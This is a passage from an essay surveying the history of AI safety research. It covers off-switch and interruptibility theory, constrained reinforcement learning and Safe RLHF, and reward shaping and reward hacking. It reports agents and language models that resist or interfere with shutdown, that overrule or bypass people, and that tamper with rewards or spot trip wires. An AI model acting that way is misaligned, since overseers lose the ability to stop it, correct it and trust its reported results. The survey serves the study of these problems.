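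Soares and colleagues looked for a way to add a shutdown button to an agent that maximises expected utility. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 from finishing its task and 0 from being shut down. It then has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button. If the designers raise the reward for shutting down to 15, it has a reason to get the button pressed. They can instead set the reward at exactly 10, an approach called utility indifference, which Armstrong had proposed earlier. The agent then neither gains nor loses when somebody presses the button, but it also has no reason to keep the button working or to build one into any agents it creates. Soares and colleagues wanted the agent to do both of these things as well, and they did not find a design that met all their requirements.

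*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong, gives the example of a learning robot that gets more reward for fetching boxes from outside a warehouse than for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, a person takes over and brings the robot inside. If the robot learns that its trips outside keep getting cut short, it may come to prefer staying inside, although nobody intended this. Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it ends up with the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it.

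"Safely Interruptible Agents" found that, under suitable conditions, a standard algorithm called Q-learning already prevents a person's interruptions from biasing what a robot learns. It values an action by the best move available afterwards, even if a person then forces the robot to make another. A similar algorithm called Sarsa uses the move that actually follows, so if a person forces the robot back inside, Sarsa lowers the value it assigns to going outside. A small change to Sarsa fixes this.

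*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) groups this result with utility indifference. It also describes agents that behave as if shutdown were certain not to happen, and notes that Armstrong showed this is equivalent to indifference in a certain sense. The review's remaining approach is to make the agent uncertain about its objective.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) built this uncertainty into a model with one robot and one human. The model follows their earlier work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent works towards a reward that only the person knows. The robot can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off (worth 0), or tell her what it proposes and let her decide whether to switch it off. It is trying to do what is best for her, but only she knows for sure what the action is worth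 to her.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the robot defers to a person who always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the difference between deferring and the best alternative Δ. They proved that with a rational human

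> Δ = min(expected gain from good cases, expected loss from bad cases)

where each expectation includes the probability of the case. Here Δ is the smaller of 6 and 8, which is 6. Their theorem says that Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be good and could be bad. Such a robot has a reason to keep its off-switch working, because a press tells it that the action would have been a mistake.

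Horvitz's method gives the same answer. Let p be the probability that the action is good, and suppose asking a question lowers the payoff by 1. Asking is then worth 10p − 1, acting is worth 30p − 20, and doing nothing is worth 0. The agent should ask when p is between 10% and 95%. If questions are free, the range becomes 0 to 100%, so the agent should ask unless it is certain. This is the 2016 theorem for the case of two possible outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that it resembles an established result in decision theory, that free information can't lower the expected value of a decision.

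They went beyond this by considering people who make mistakes. Suppose the person errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. She then allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. If waiting for her costs c, deferring is worth

> 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e − c = 6 − 14e − c

If c is 0, the robot should defer to the person as long as she is wrong less than about 43% of the time. If she is wrong more often than that, it should switch itself off.

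A more confident robot is harder to control. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it should bypass her if it expects her to be wrong more than about 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this was sometimes appropriate. Their example was a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off-switch. In their own model, the person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They used a bell curve for the robot's beliefs and plotted how its choice depends on its uncertainty and the person's reliability. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast the problem as a game of incomplete information, in which chance first picks the action's value and only the human sees it.

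The off-switch game therefore explains the 6 and the 14e but leaves out c, which Scerri and colleagues studied in detail. Their general model also allows for mistakes by the person, but the deployed Friday assumed that e was 0.

To see the effect of c, suppose the person is a perfect judge but isn't at her desk. She has an even chance of replying in each five-minute period, and each period of waiting costs 1. The agent waits two periods on average, so asking and waiting is worth 4. Now suppose the first period costs 1, the second 2, the third 4, and so on. Waiting until she replies then has an infinite expected cost. The third period alone costs 4 and gives only an even chance of gaining 6, so the agent should take the decision back after ten minutes. It should then drop the action, because acting without her is worth −2. This strategy is worth 2.5.

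The off-switch game doesn't include the possibility that the person never replies. Deferring to someone who never sees the message is worth −2, the same as acting without asking, if the developer treats silence as permission, and 0 if he treats it as refusal. The whole benefit of deferring can depend on this choice, but the theorem doesn't help him make it.

### When the agent is wrong about its own uncertainty

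The theorem also assumes that the robot considers the true payoffs possible. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error violates this assumption. An AI system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. In one case out of ten, a programmer has got the sign wrong, and the system believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, or either 2 or 54.

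The faulty system is still uncertain about θ, but it rates the risky action as better for both values of θ. The human can tell it to stop, but it will learn nothing from this that changes its choice. In 5% of cases the result is a loss of 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since the human can never gain more than 2, she would do better not to use the system.

Carey then tried several repairs. If the programmers make the system obey every shutdown order, the human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the system ignores her. Her expected value rises to 0.9. This repair fails if the system can avoid situations where the button works. Giving the system a large reward for shutting down makes even a correct system shut down, so the human gets nothing. Under a simple form of utility indifference, the system accepts the button if avoiding it is slightly worse for the system than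 leaving it alone, but avoids the button if it can gain slightly by using the parts.

Carey wanted shutdown to depend on a much weaker assumption, such as one small verified module working correctly. Perkins and Barto's restricted controllers and the later shields are similarly independent of the learner, and so are Pynadath and Tambe's forbidden actions, which stay forbidden however badly someone sets Friday's rewards. None of these methods protects against an agent that can find a way around the module, which is the case that worried Carey.

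Obedience has drawbacks too. In 2017, before Carey's paper appeared, Smitha Milli and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell, argued that an agent that obeys every order repeats every human mistake. They proved that an agent with correct beliefs about a person's reward does at least as well on average by departing from her orders as by following them. Carey replied that the agents in his examples don't have correct beliefs. Milli and colleagues also proposed that the agent begin by following orders and then check how well its model predicts them. Carey objected that this check catches only some errors, and that the agent remains incorrigible with respect to the rest. *AGI Safety Literature Review* describes the two sides as disagreeing about whether the robot's willingness to overrule people is a feature or a bug.

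Carey has the better argument about an off-switch, since people need it most when the designers have made a mistake they don't know about. Milli and colleagues are more convincing about everyday decisions, where blind obedience would make an assistant less useful. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that an agent with too much uncertainty about rewards may also perform badly, and suggests testing ways to improve corrigibility that don't depend on that uncertainty.

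*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers one such way, which is to give the agent several separate rewards in strict order, so that it considers its task only after satisfying the ones for safety. The paper also proves that no single reward function whose total the agent maximises can meet all of Soares and colleagues' criteria in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent can shut down, which is worth 0 from then on, or tamper with its reward, which fixes it at more than twice the highest normal level.

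Weld and Etzioni had also ranked their rules strictly. The 2025 proof gives a reason for such a ranking that didn't apply to their planner, which couldn't tamper with its own goals.

### Shutdown in language models

By 2025, researchers could test some of these concerns on real systems. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit, reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) that several leading models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Some did so even when told to allow the shutdown. How often models interfered depended heavily on the wording of their instructions. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of the experiment and found that the resistance disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. They attributed the behaviour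 to ambiguous instructions and saw no need to assume a drive for self-preservation.

These results come from artificial tests of 2025 models, so they are weak evidence of how often newer models would resist in ordinary use. They support the general concern that an agent may put its task ahead of being stopped, but the behaviour could come from a habit of finishing tasks, picked up in training, rather than from a calculation that the off-switch lowers expected utility. The remedy from the off-switch game is hard to apply here because a developer can't open a language model and widen its probability distribution over what people want. The developer can train it to ask more often, or give the surrounding software a stop command that works whatever the model does.

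### What the later work repeated and what it left out

In 1999, Horvitz published a rule for choosing between acting, asking and doing nothing. Anyone who knew its thresholds could have derived the simplest case of the off-switch theorem in an afternoon. The two groups of researchers also had some connection. Scerri and colleagues compared handing over a decision to choosing which computation to run, and cited a 1989 paper on that subject by Stuart Russell, who also co-wrote "The Off-Switch Game".

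However, little of this work duplicated earlier research, although some of the arithmetic was old. Horvitz's program, LookOut, was uncertain about what its user wanted at the moment, but it had no way to take her choice away. Soares and colleagues asked what would happen if an agent could take that choice away and had a reason to. That question could not have arisen with LookOut or the Elves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then found conditions under which the reason disappears, and Carey found realistic errors that bring it back.

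There is a stronger case that alignment research lost something by neglecting earlier work on delayed human replies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed several complications for later study, including a penalty for disabling the switch, more options for the robot and a second human. They didn't mention a human who replies too late, although Scerri and colleagues had already published a model of this that had been in use for seven months. Waiting time could have been included without new theory, by adding a term to the formula and deciding how to interpret a missing reply.

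What happened with the Elves is also more relevant now than it was in 2016. A person who leaves a coding agent running overnight is in much the same position as a researcher whose Friday couldn't reach her before a meeting. The coding agent can wait until morning, choose a step that is easy to reverse, or guess. A developer who had read about the weekly research meeting that Friday cancelled would at least know not to rely on a fixed five-minute limit.

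## Safety limits in reinforcement learning, where the older mathematics was kept

Pynadath and Tambe's rules for Friday allowed no risk of reaching a forbidden state. Other researchers of the period let the designer set a risk limit above zero and had the agent earn as much reward as it could within that limit. Alignment researchers adopted this approach with its original vocabulary, cited its sources, and now use it to train language models. It is the best counterexample to the claim that they neglected older work.

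### Worst cases and error states

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent maximises its average return, the total reward it collects, even if the return is sometimes terrible. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed judging each policy by its worst possible outcome. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe his example of two policies with average returns of 311 + 2γ and 310 + 2γ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The first policy's return can fall to 44 + 2γ, while the second's never falls below its average. An ordinary agent picks the first policy because its average is one point higher, but an agent using Heger's criterion picks the second.

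Heger also gave an algorithm for learning such policies. Ordinary Q-learning moves its estimate of an action's value towards whatever result it has just observed. Heger's version changes the estimate only if the new result is lower:

> Q̂(s, a) ← min( Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) )

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. One bad result permanently lowers the estimate. According to García and Fernández, Chris Gaskett tested this in 2003 in a simulated world with a cliff and found the agent so pessimistic that its caution could do more harm than good. If any step might end in a fall, careful and careless policies have the same worst case, so the agent has no reason to be careful. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, a 2002 paper by Mihatsch and Neuneier, calls the worst-case criterion typically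 too restrictive. Heger had himself suggested a milder version that ignores outcomes less likely than a chosen probability.

Constrained MDPs keep the average and add a second one. At each step the agent receives a cost as well as a reward, and the designer limits the expected total cost. Eitan Altman set out the theory in his 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. If J_r(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π, J_c(π) its expected total cost and d the limit, the agent's problem is to

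> maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, first published in 2005, Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) explained why a designer might want a cost separate from the reward. In a chemical plant, for example, the reward is the yield. If the designer subtracted a large number for an explosion, the agent would generally avoid explosions, but nobody would know how likely one still was. It also seemed wrong to them to combine the cost of an explosion with the yield in one sum when lives are at stake.

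They defined risk as the probability of entering an "error state", such as a tank that has overflowed. To fit this into a constrained MDP, they assigned a cost of 1 to entering an error state, which ends the run, and a cost of 0 to every other step. The expected total cost then equals the probability of entering an error state. A limit of 0.1 means that at most one run in ten may end in an error state.

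### The price of a limit

Suppose a warehouse robot can follow a fast policy, which earns a reward of 10 at an expected cost of 0.3, or a slow one, which earns 6 at an expected cost of 0.05. The limit on expected cost is 0.1, so the fast policy breaks it and the slow policy leaves half of it unused. The robot can stay within the limit and earn more than 6 on average by choosing between the policies at random before each run. If it picks the fast policy with probability q, its expected cost is 0.05 + 0.25q, which reaches the limit at q = 0.2. Its expected reward is then 6 + 4 × 0.2 = 6.8.

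A standard result in the older theory is that a safe agent may need to choose some actions at random. Geibel and Wysotzki cite a 1996 theorem by Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz, which covers a fixed starting state, a single constraint, and rewards and costs that are discounted equally. Under these conditions, an optimal policy exists that chooses at random in at most one state, and only between two actions.

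A learner usually finds such a policy through the Lagrangian, which puts a price λ on cost:

> L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ × (J_c(π) − d)

The learner changes π to increase L and changes λ, which can't be negative, to decrease L, so it raises λ while the agent is over the limit and lowers it while the agent is under. For the warehouse robot, the two policies give the same L when 10 − 0.3λ = 6 − 0.05λ, so λ = 16. Both then give L = 6.8, which equals the best mixture's reward.

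The robot always drives fast if λ is 15 and always drives slowly if λ is 17. A designer who guessed a fixed penalty of 10 would therefore end up at three times the safety limit and find out only after training. With a constraint, she states the limit and the learning algorithm calculates the penalty. She can also use the multiplier to see how much reward she would lose by tightening the limit. Lowering it from 0.10 to 0.09 would reduce the best reward by 0.16.

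Geibel and Wysotzki wanted predictable behaviour, so they considered only policies that don't randomise. Their learner maximises ξ × value − risk. It starts with ξ at 0, so it first looks for the safest policy it can find, which shows whether any policy is likely to meet the limit. It then raises ξ in small steps until the risk exceeds the limit. The warehouse robot would switch from slow to fast when ξ passed 1/16, the inverse of the multiplier. Its risk would jump to 0.3, so the learner would return to the slow policy, giving up 0.8 of reward for predictability.

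They tried the method on a simulated tank that feeds a distillation column. The controller had to keep the outflow near 0.8 for 16 steps while the inflow varied at random, and the tank's level had to stay between 0.25 and 0.75. With a permitted failure probability of 10%, the learned controller's total squared deviation from 0.8 averaged 0.02, compared with 0.0484 for an earlier method based on the tank's equations. Much of the advantage came from reading the tank's level at each step, whereas the earlier method fixed the whole schedule in advance. Without the reading, the learned controller's deviation rose to 0.0622.

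Geibel and Wysotzki also ran Mihatsch and Neuneier's algorithm, which links risk to variation in the return, on the tank. The agent held the outflow at exactly 0.8 whatever the level was. Its return was perfect every time, so there was no variation to avoid, and the algorithm didn't penalize it for letting the tank leave its permitted range.

### How the older work reached alignment research

García and Fernández sorted this literature into methods that change what an agent optimises and methods that change how it explores. The first group includes Heger's worst-case learning, Geibel and Wysotzki's error states, and constrained MDPs. The second includes learning from demonstrations and asking a teacher for help. In one of their examples of constrained learning, New York State's tax department deployed a system in 2010 that planned tax collection under legal, business and resource constraints.

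They acknowledged the drawbacks. Designers have trouble choosing a limit, and a constraint on the average return does not prevent a fatal mistake in the short term. Geibel and Wysotzki's learner also has to reach error states repeatedly before it can estimate how likely they are. This is acceptable when the error is a simulated tank overflowing, but few people would let a real helicopter crash repeatedly.

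In 2016 Amodei and colleagues listed safe exploration, which means learning by trial and error without disastrous errors, as one of five AI safety problems. They called it arguably the most studied of the five, so they referred readers to García and Fernández's survey and one other review instead of covering the literature themselves. They left out Altman's book, but the omission can't have done much harm, because the survey cites Heger, Geibel and Wysotzki, and Altman's earlier work on constrained Markov processes. Readers interested in side effects had no comparable survey.

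Amodei and colleagues noted that programmers can often hard-code ways to avoid known dangers, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground. They thought this would fail for an agent that runs a power grid, where too many things can go wrong. They also noted that nobody had tested the risk-sensitive methods with deep neural networks, and suggested building a set of test environments with many different pitfalls.

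*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), by Joshua Achiam and colleagues, introduced an algorithm (CPO) that trains deep networks under constraints. It calculates a new penalty from scratch at every update to try to keep the agent within its limit throughout training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (November 2019) announced a set of environments for measuring progress on agents that respect safety constraints while they train.

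Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described the environments and proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to formulate safe exploration. They credited the framework to Altman's 1999 book, which Amodei had left out three years earlier.

Safety Gym has 18 environments with constraints. They combine three simulated robots (a simple point, a car and a four-legged "Doggo") with three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box) and two densities of obstacles. Each episode has a new random layout and lasts 1,000 steps. The agent pays a cost of 1 for every step in which it does something unsafe, such as touching a vase or entering a hazardous area, and Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25. They compared the final results with those of PPO, a common training algorithm, run without a constraint:

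| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO with an adaptive multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO, a similar algorithm, with an adaptive multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The multiplier from the older mathematics enforced the limit much better than CPO, the algorithm from 2017. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's failure to approximation errors and noted that their result contradicted the original CPO paper by Achiam and colleagues. They tuned each class of algorithm by hand and ran three random seeds per environment, so the exact ranking may not be reliable.

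In these tests, the safety constraints reduced the reward of the two agents with multipliers by two-thirds or more, and with PPO the four-legged robot got almost no reward. Both agents still caused about a quarter as much harm during training as the unconstrained agent, because this kind of agent learns what is unsafe by doing it. Part of the problem is that λ reacts late and then overshoots. In 2020 Adam Stooke, Achiam and Pieter Abbeel reduced these swings by adjusting λ with a PID controller, a standard device in industrial control.

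### Language models under a limit

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. The people comparing answers may be torn between a helpful one and a harmless one.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, therefore collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. From the first they trained a reward model r and from the second a cost model c. For a prompt x and an answer y, the language model has to

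> maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

where E stands for the average over prompts and answers. Training also penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The multiplier λ rises and falls during training, as it does for the warehouse robot. Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, through three rounds of this, and human evaluators found it considerably more helpful and more harmless than before.

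Later papers explicitly cite the work they build on. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) traces the training algorithm to Ray and colleagues, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) cites Altman's book for the constrained formulation.

Constraining the average cost soon caused difficulties. In the 2024 paper's version, an answer counts as safe if its cost is at most 0, so safe answers can have negative costs. Suppose a model gives nine answers with a cost of −1 and one dangerous answer with a cost of 8. The average cost is −0.1, so the model satisfies a limit of 0 even though one answer in ten is dangerous. To address this, the 2024 paper applies the constraint to each prompt separately.

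*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses a different weakness. Developers can only estimate the average cost from a sample of answers, and the paper argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to stay within the limit. Its method, HC-RLHF, is designed to meet the limit with a high probability that the developer chooses in advance.

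*Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty, which can work if it applies only to the part of the cost above the limit. The designer still has to guess the penalty, but the guess only has to be high enough. For the warehouse robot, any such penalty above 16 per unit makes the 20% mixture the best choice.

Further variants had appeared by July 2026. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists SafeDPO, which solves the constrained problem by supervised learning, and RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs instead of the average cost. The paper's method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates its answer, so a developer could change the trade-off without retraining the model.

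### Why this mathematics carried over

A constrained MDP requires a number for cost and a way to estimate its average. The policy can be a table, a diagram or a network with billions of parameters, because anyone can run it and add up the costs. Weld and Etzioni needed a full symbolic description of the world, but Geibel and Wysotzki needed only a signal that the tank had left its permitted range. They were already using small neural networks in 2005, and their learner didn't need the equations that govern the tank.

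Deep learning researchers kept the older theory's constrained objective and multiplier but gave up most of its guarantees. Many of the older algorithms require a known model with a finite number of states, and Geibel and Wysotzki had already been unable to use them for the tank, whose level varies continuously. They warned that learning with neural networks might not converge and that nobody could guarantee its performance beforehand.

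The older work probably also benefited from staying in its field. Heger published in the same year as Weld and Etzioni, but he wrote about MDPs and Q-learning, which reinforcement learning researchers still used two decades later. García and Fernández could therefore discuss his method alongside recent ones without restating it in different terms.

### Where the cost comes from, and what an average allows

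Someone still has to decide what counts as a cost. The easier goal environments in Safety Gym each contain a vase, but the designers left vases out of that cost function, so an agent can break the vase and still satisfy the constraint. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constrained learning is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it". They reply that designers can learn cost functions from human judgments just as they learn rewards, and that a learned prohibition should transfer better between tasks, since "Do not strike a human" applies to a robot whatever it is building.

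Safe RLHF partly supports the first half of this reply, since its cost comes from human judgments. But the language model is then trained to satisfy the cost model, which is itself a trained network and may be wrong about unfamiliar answers. HC-RLHF's guarantee also applies to the cost model's scores, so it can't rule out harm that the cost model doesn't detect.

Even a perfect measure of cost leaves the question of which statistic to limit. Suppose one disk-cleaning assistant loses a single irreplaceable file in every tenth run, and another loses 100,000 files in one run out of a million:

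| | One file in every tenth run | 100,000 files in one run out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected files lost per run | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of losing anything | 10% | 0.0001% |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of runs | 1 | 10 |
| Worst case | 1 | 100,000 |

Under an ordinary constrained MDP, the two assistants are equally safe. The second is safer by Geibel and Wysotzki's measure of risk, but the first is safer by Heger's criterion. The first is also safer, by a smaller margin, on the average over the worst runs, which Yinlam Chow and colleagues used as a constraint in 2015. Most owners would probably choose the first assistant, since they can tolerate losing a file occasionally. If any loss would be a catastrophe, they should choose the second.

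Rare disasters are also hard to measure. In 100,000 training runs, the second assistant has about a 90% chance of never having its accident. If the accident never happens, every statistic calculated from those runs will make the assistant look perfectly safe, so choosing a better statistic wouldn't help. A designer who anticipated the accident can block it with a shield or a verified controller.

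### What closer attention would have added

The older result needed little change, and alignment researchers used it once they took up the problem. They also made substantial additions, most importantly a cost function learned from people's judgments, which nobody had in 1999. They do not seem to have lost much time, since RLHF became a standard way to train chatbots only around 2022 and Safe RLHF followed in 2023.

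A closer reading of Geibel and Wysotzki might still have improved Safe RLHF's choice of cost. Their cost is 1 for an accident and 0 otherwise, so good behaviour cannot offset an accident. With that cost in Safe RLHF, a limit of 0.02 would mean that at most 2% of answers may be unsafe, and the nine harmless answers could not have made up for the dangerous one. However, a rude remark would count as much as instructions for making a poison. A developer could reduce this problem by setting separate limits for minor and serious harms, since a constrained MDP allows any number of costs.

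Geibel and Wysotzki's learner looks for the safest policy first and pursues reward only afterwards, whereas Ray and colleagues' agents pursued safety and reward together from the start. Starting with safety might have been worth trying in Safety Gym too. A four-legged robot trained this way might never learn to walk, because its safest policy may be to stand still. But Ray and colleagues' safest agents hardly got the robot to its goals either, so trying it would have risked little.

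## Faulty reward functions before and after 2016

A mistake in the reward function can make an agent behave badly even if it stays within a safety limit, because it still tries to collect as much reward as it can. Reinforcement learning researchers encountered such mistakes in the 1990s, often while trying to make agents learn faster. They published an exact fix for one kind of mistake in 1999, and algorithms for inferring rewards instead of writing them by hand in 2000.

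### The bicycle and the radio

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent rewarded only at the goal may fall over thousands of times before it gets there, and until then it learns nothing about where to go. Designers therefore often add small rewards for progress. They call this shaping, a term from behavioural psychology.

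In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned a reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

Another early case involved no shaping. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm changed electronic circuits at random and kept those that came closest to producing a regular signal. One successful circuit had become a radio receiver that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer instead of generating its own signal. Unlike the bicycle's designers, who spoiled a sound goal with a bonus, Bird and Layzell used a main score that was itself incomplete, because it measured the signal but not its source.

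### A bonus that cancels over each lap

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses a designer can add without changing the best policy. A loop with two states illustrates the idea. Suppose an agent starts at A and can step to B. From B it can step back to A or on to the goal, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. To help the agent, the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step back.

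The direct route now earns 12. An agent that goes to B and returns to A before heading for the goal earns 13, and one that makes a hundred such laps first earns 112. Each lap adds 1, so the agent earns the most by repeating the lap forever and never reaching the goal.

Ng and colleagues' remedy is to give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to calculate the bonus for a step from s to s′ as

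> F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ again discounts later rewards. To begin with, let γ be 1, so that later rewards count in full. The designer can set each potential to minus the number of steps left, which gives −2 at A, −1 at B and 0 at the goal.

| Step | Simple bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | +1 | +1 |
| B to the goal | +1 | +1 |
| B back to A | 0 | −1 |
| One lap, from A to B and back | +1 | 0 |

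With the potential-based bonus, the agent earns 12 whether it goes straight to the goal or makes a hundred laps first. Bonuses around longer loops also cancel, because the agent gains a state's potential when it enters and loses the same amount when it leaves. The total bonus depends only on the potentials of the first and last states, so it is the same for every route from A to the goal.

If γ is 0.9, the bonuses from a single lap no longer cancel exactly and are worth 0.38. But an agent that circles forever collects bonuses worth 2 in total, the same as on the direct route, and never receives the reward for arriving.

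Toryn Klassen, one of the planning researchers who took up side effects in 2022, had presented the theorem to a course in Toronto six years earlier. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides named after the original paper, gives a short proof. Let Q*(s, a) be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. Adding the bonus changes this value to

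> Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

The amount subtracted is the same for every action available in s, so the action that was best before is still best. The same subtraction applies to every policy, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal too. When γ is 1, the proof also assumes that every policy eventually ends the run and sets the final state's potential to 0.

Ng and colleagues also proved that if a designer knows nothing else about the environment, no other kind of bonus is safe, because each will make a worse policy look best in some environment. They traced some "well-known 'bugs'" in shaping to bonuses of the wrong form.

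The theorem allows any potential, but some help more than others. The ideal potential of a state is the total reward that the best policy would collect from there, which the designer usually doesn't know. In one test by Ng and colleagues, an agent crossed a grid on which its moves succeeded 80% of the time, so they estimated this total from the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Such estimates cut learning time substantially. Wiewiora later proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that the bonus has the same effect on learning as changing the agent's initial estimates of what its actions are worth. The bonus therefore guides what the agent tries first, and experience can correct that guidance.

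The theorem preserves the best policy even when that policy is bad, which is an important limit. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook describes a vacuum robot that earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt. Its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. That will still be the best policy if a designer adds any potential-based bonus to the reward.

### Inferring the reward from behaviour

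Russell had suggested another approach in 1998, which he and Andrew Ng developed in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). In inverse reinforcement learning, the algorithm observes a person's behaviour and looks for the reward that person is maximising, instead of being given a reward. This might help a designer who can't define good driving but can record a good driver.

The algorithm assumes that the person acts optimally and looks for rewards under which no other policy would have done better. There are always many such rewards, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell therefore preferred a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

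The 1999 theorem accounts for part of this ambiguity. If a potential-based bonus doesn't change the best policy, nobody can tell from watching a person who acts optimally whether her reward contains one. This is harmless if a robot only needs a good policy for the same reward, because it will find the same policy either way. Other ambiguities can cause mistakes. A commuter who walks past a bakery every morning may like the bakery, or it may just be on the shortest route. A robot that guesses wrong will choose the same route as she does until the road is closed, and then it may choose a different one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extended the theorem by describing every change to a reward that leaves the optimal policies unchanged. It also compared how much ambiguity different kinds of data leave, so that designers can judge whether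 what remains matters for their purpose.

### What "Concrete Problems" added

Amodei and colleagues gave one of their five problems the name reward hacking. They cited the evolved radio and the 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning, but neither the bicycle nor the 1999 theorem. Most of their discussion concerns why rewards go wrong, and they named six general causes:

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
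| The agent observes its goal only partly | A robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes |
| The system is complicated | A bug in the reward program lets the agent claim a very high reward |
| The reward refers to an abstract concept | A neural network judges success, and some unusual input fools it |
| A measure stops tracking success once the agent pursues it (Goodhart's law) | A robot earns its reward for using cleaning supplies, so it pours bleach down the drain |
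| The reward feeds on itself | An advertising system shows popular adverts in larger type, which makes them more popular |
| The reward is part of the agent's environment | An agent tampers with the sensor that counts its score |

The bicycle case is an example of Goodhart's law. Driving towards the goal normally goes together with reaching it, but the agent learned to maximise the first without doing the second.

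Amodei and colleagues then argued that the same causes appear in very different systems and make it hard for anyone, even a better designer, to choose the right reward. Research on those causes may therefore help more than treating each case as a designer's blunder and correcting rewards one at a time. They also expected hacks to become more common as agents and their surroundings become more complicated, just as longer programs have more bugs. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on examples and a comparison with software, and they had no count of how often hacks occur.

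Amodei and colleagues suggested about ten remedies. A second agent could search for situations that the reward function scores highly and people score badly. An agent that plans ahead could lose reward for planning to replace its reward function, since the penalty has to come while the old function is still in place. Designers could hide from the agent how its reward is calculated, or combine several rewards that are hard to fool at the same time. They could also plant a tempting vulnerability as a trip wire and stop any agent that exploits it. Amodei and colleagues also pointed out weaknesses in some of their remedies. For instance, capping the reward doesn't stop a robot from closing its eyes, and a capable agent might recognise a trip wire.

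Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described the "delusion box" in 2011. It lets an agent distort its own perceptions so that it seems to be doing well. Amodei and colleagues recommended building on this idea in experiments, using environments where the possibility arises naturally, such as a physics simulation in which the agent can bend the light that reaches its camera. A good learning method would still pursue the real objective there.

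The 1999 theorem covers what a designer adds to the main reward, so it wouldn't have solved any of the six problems, which concern the main reward itself. It still deserved a sentence in a section whose authors believed that little prior work existed, because it was an exact result about which changes to a reward are safe.

### Russell's later version

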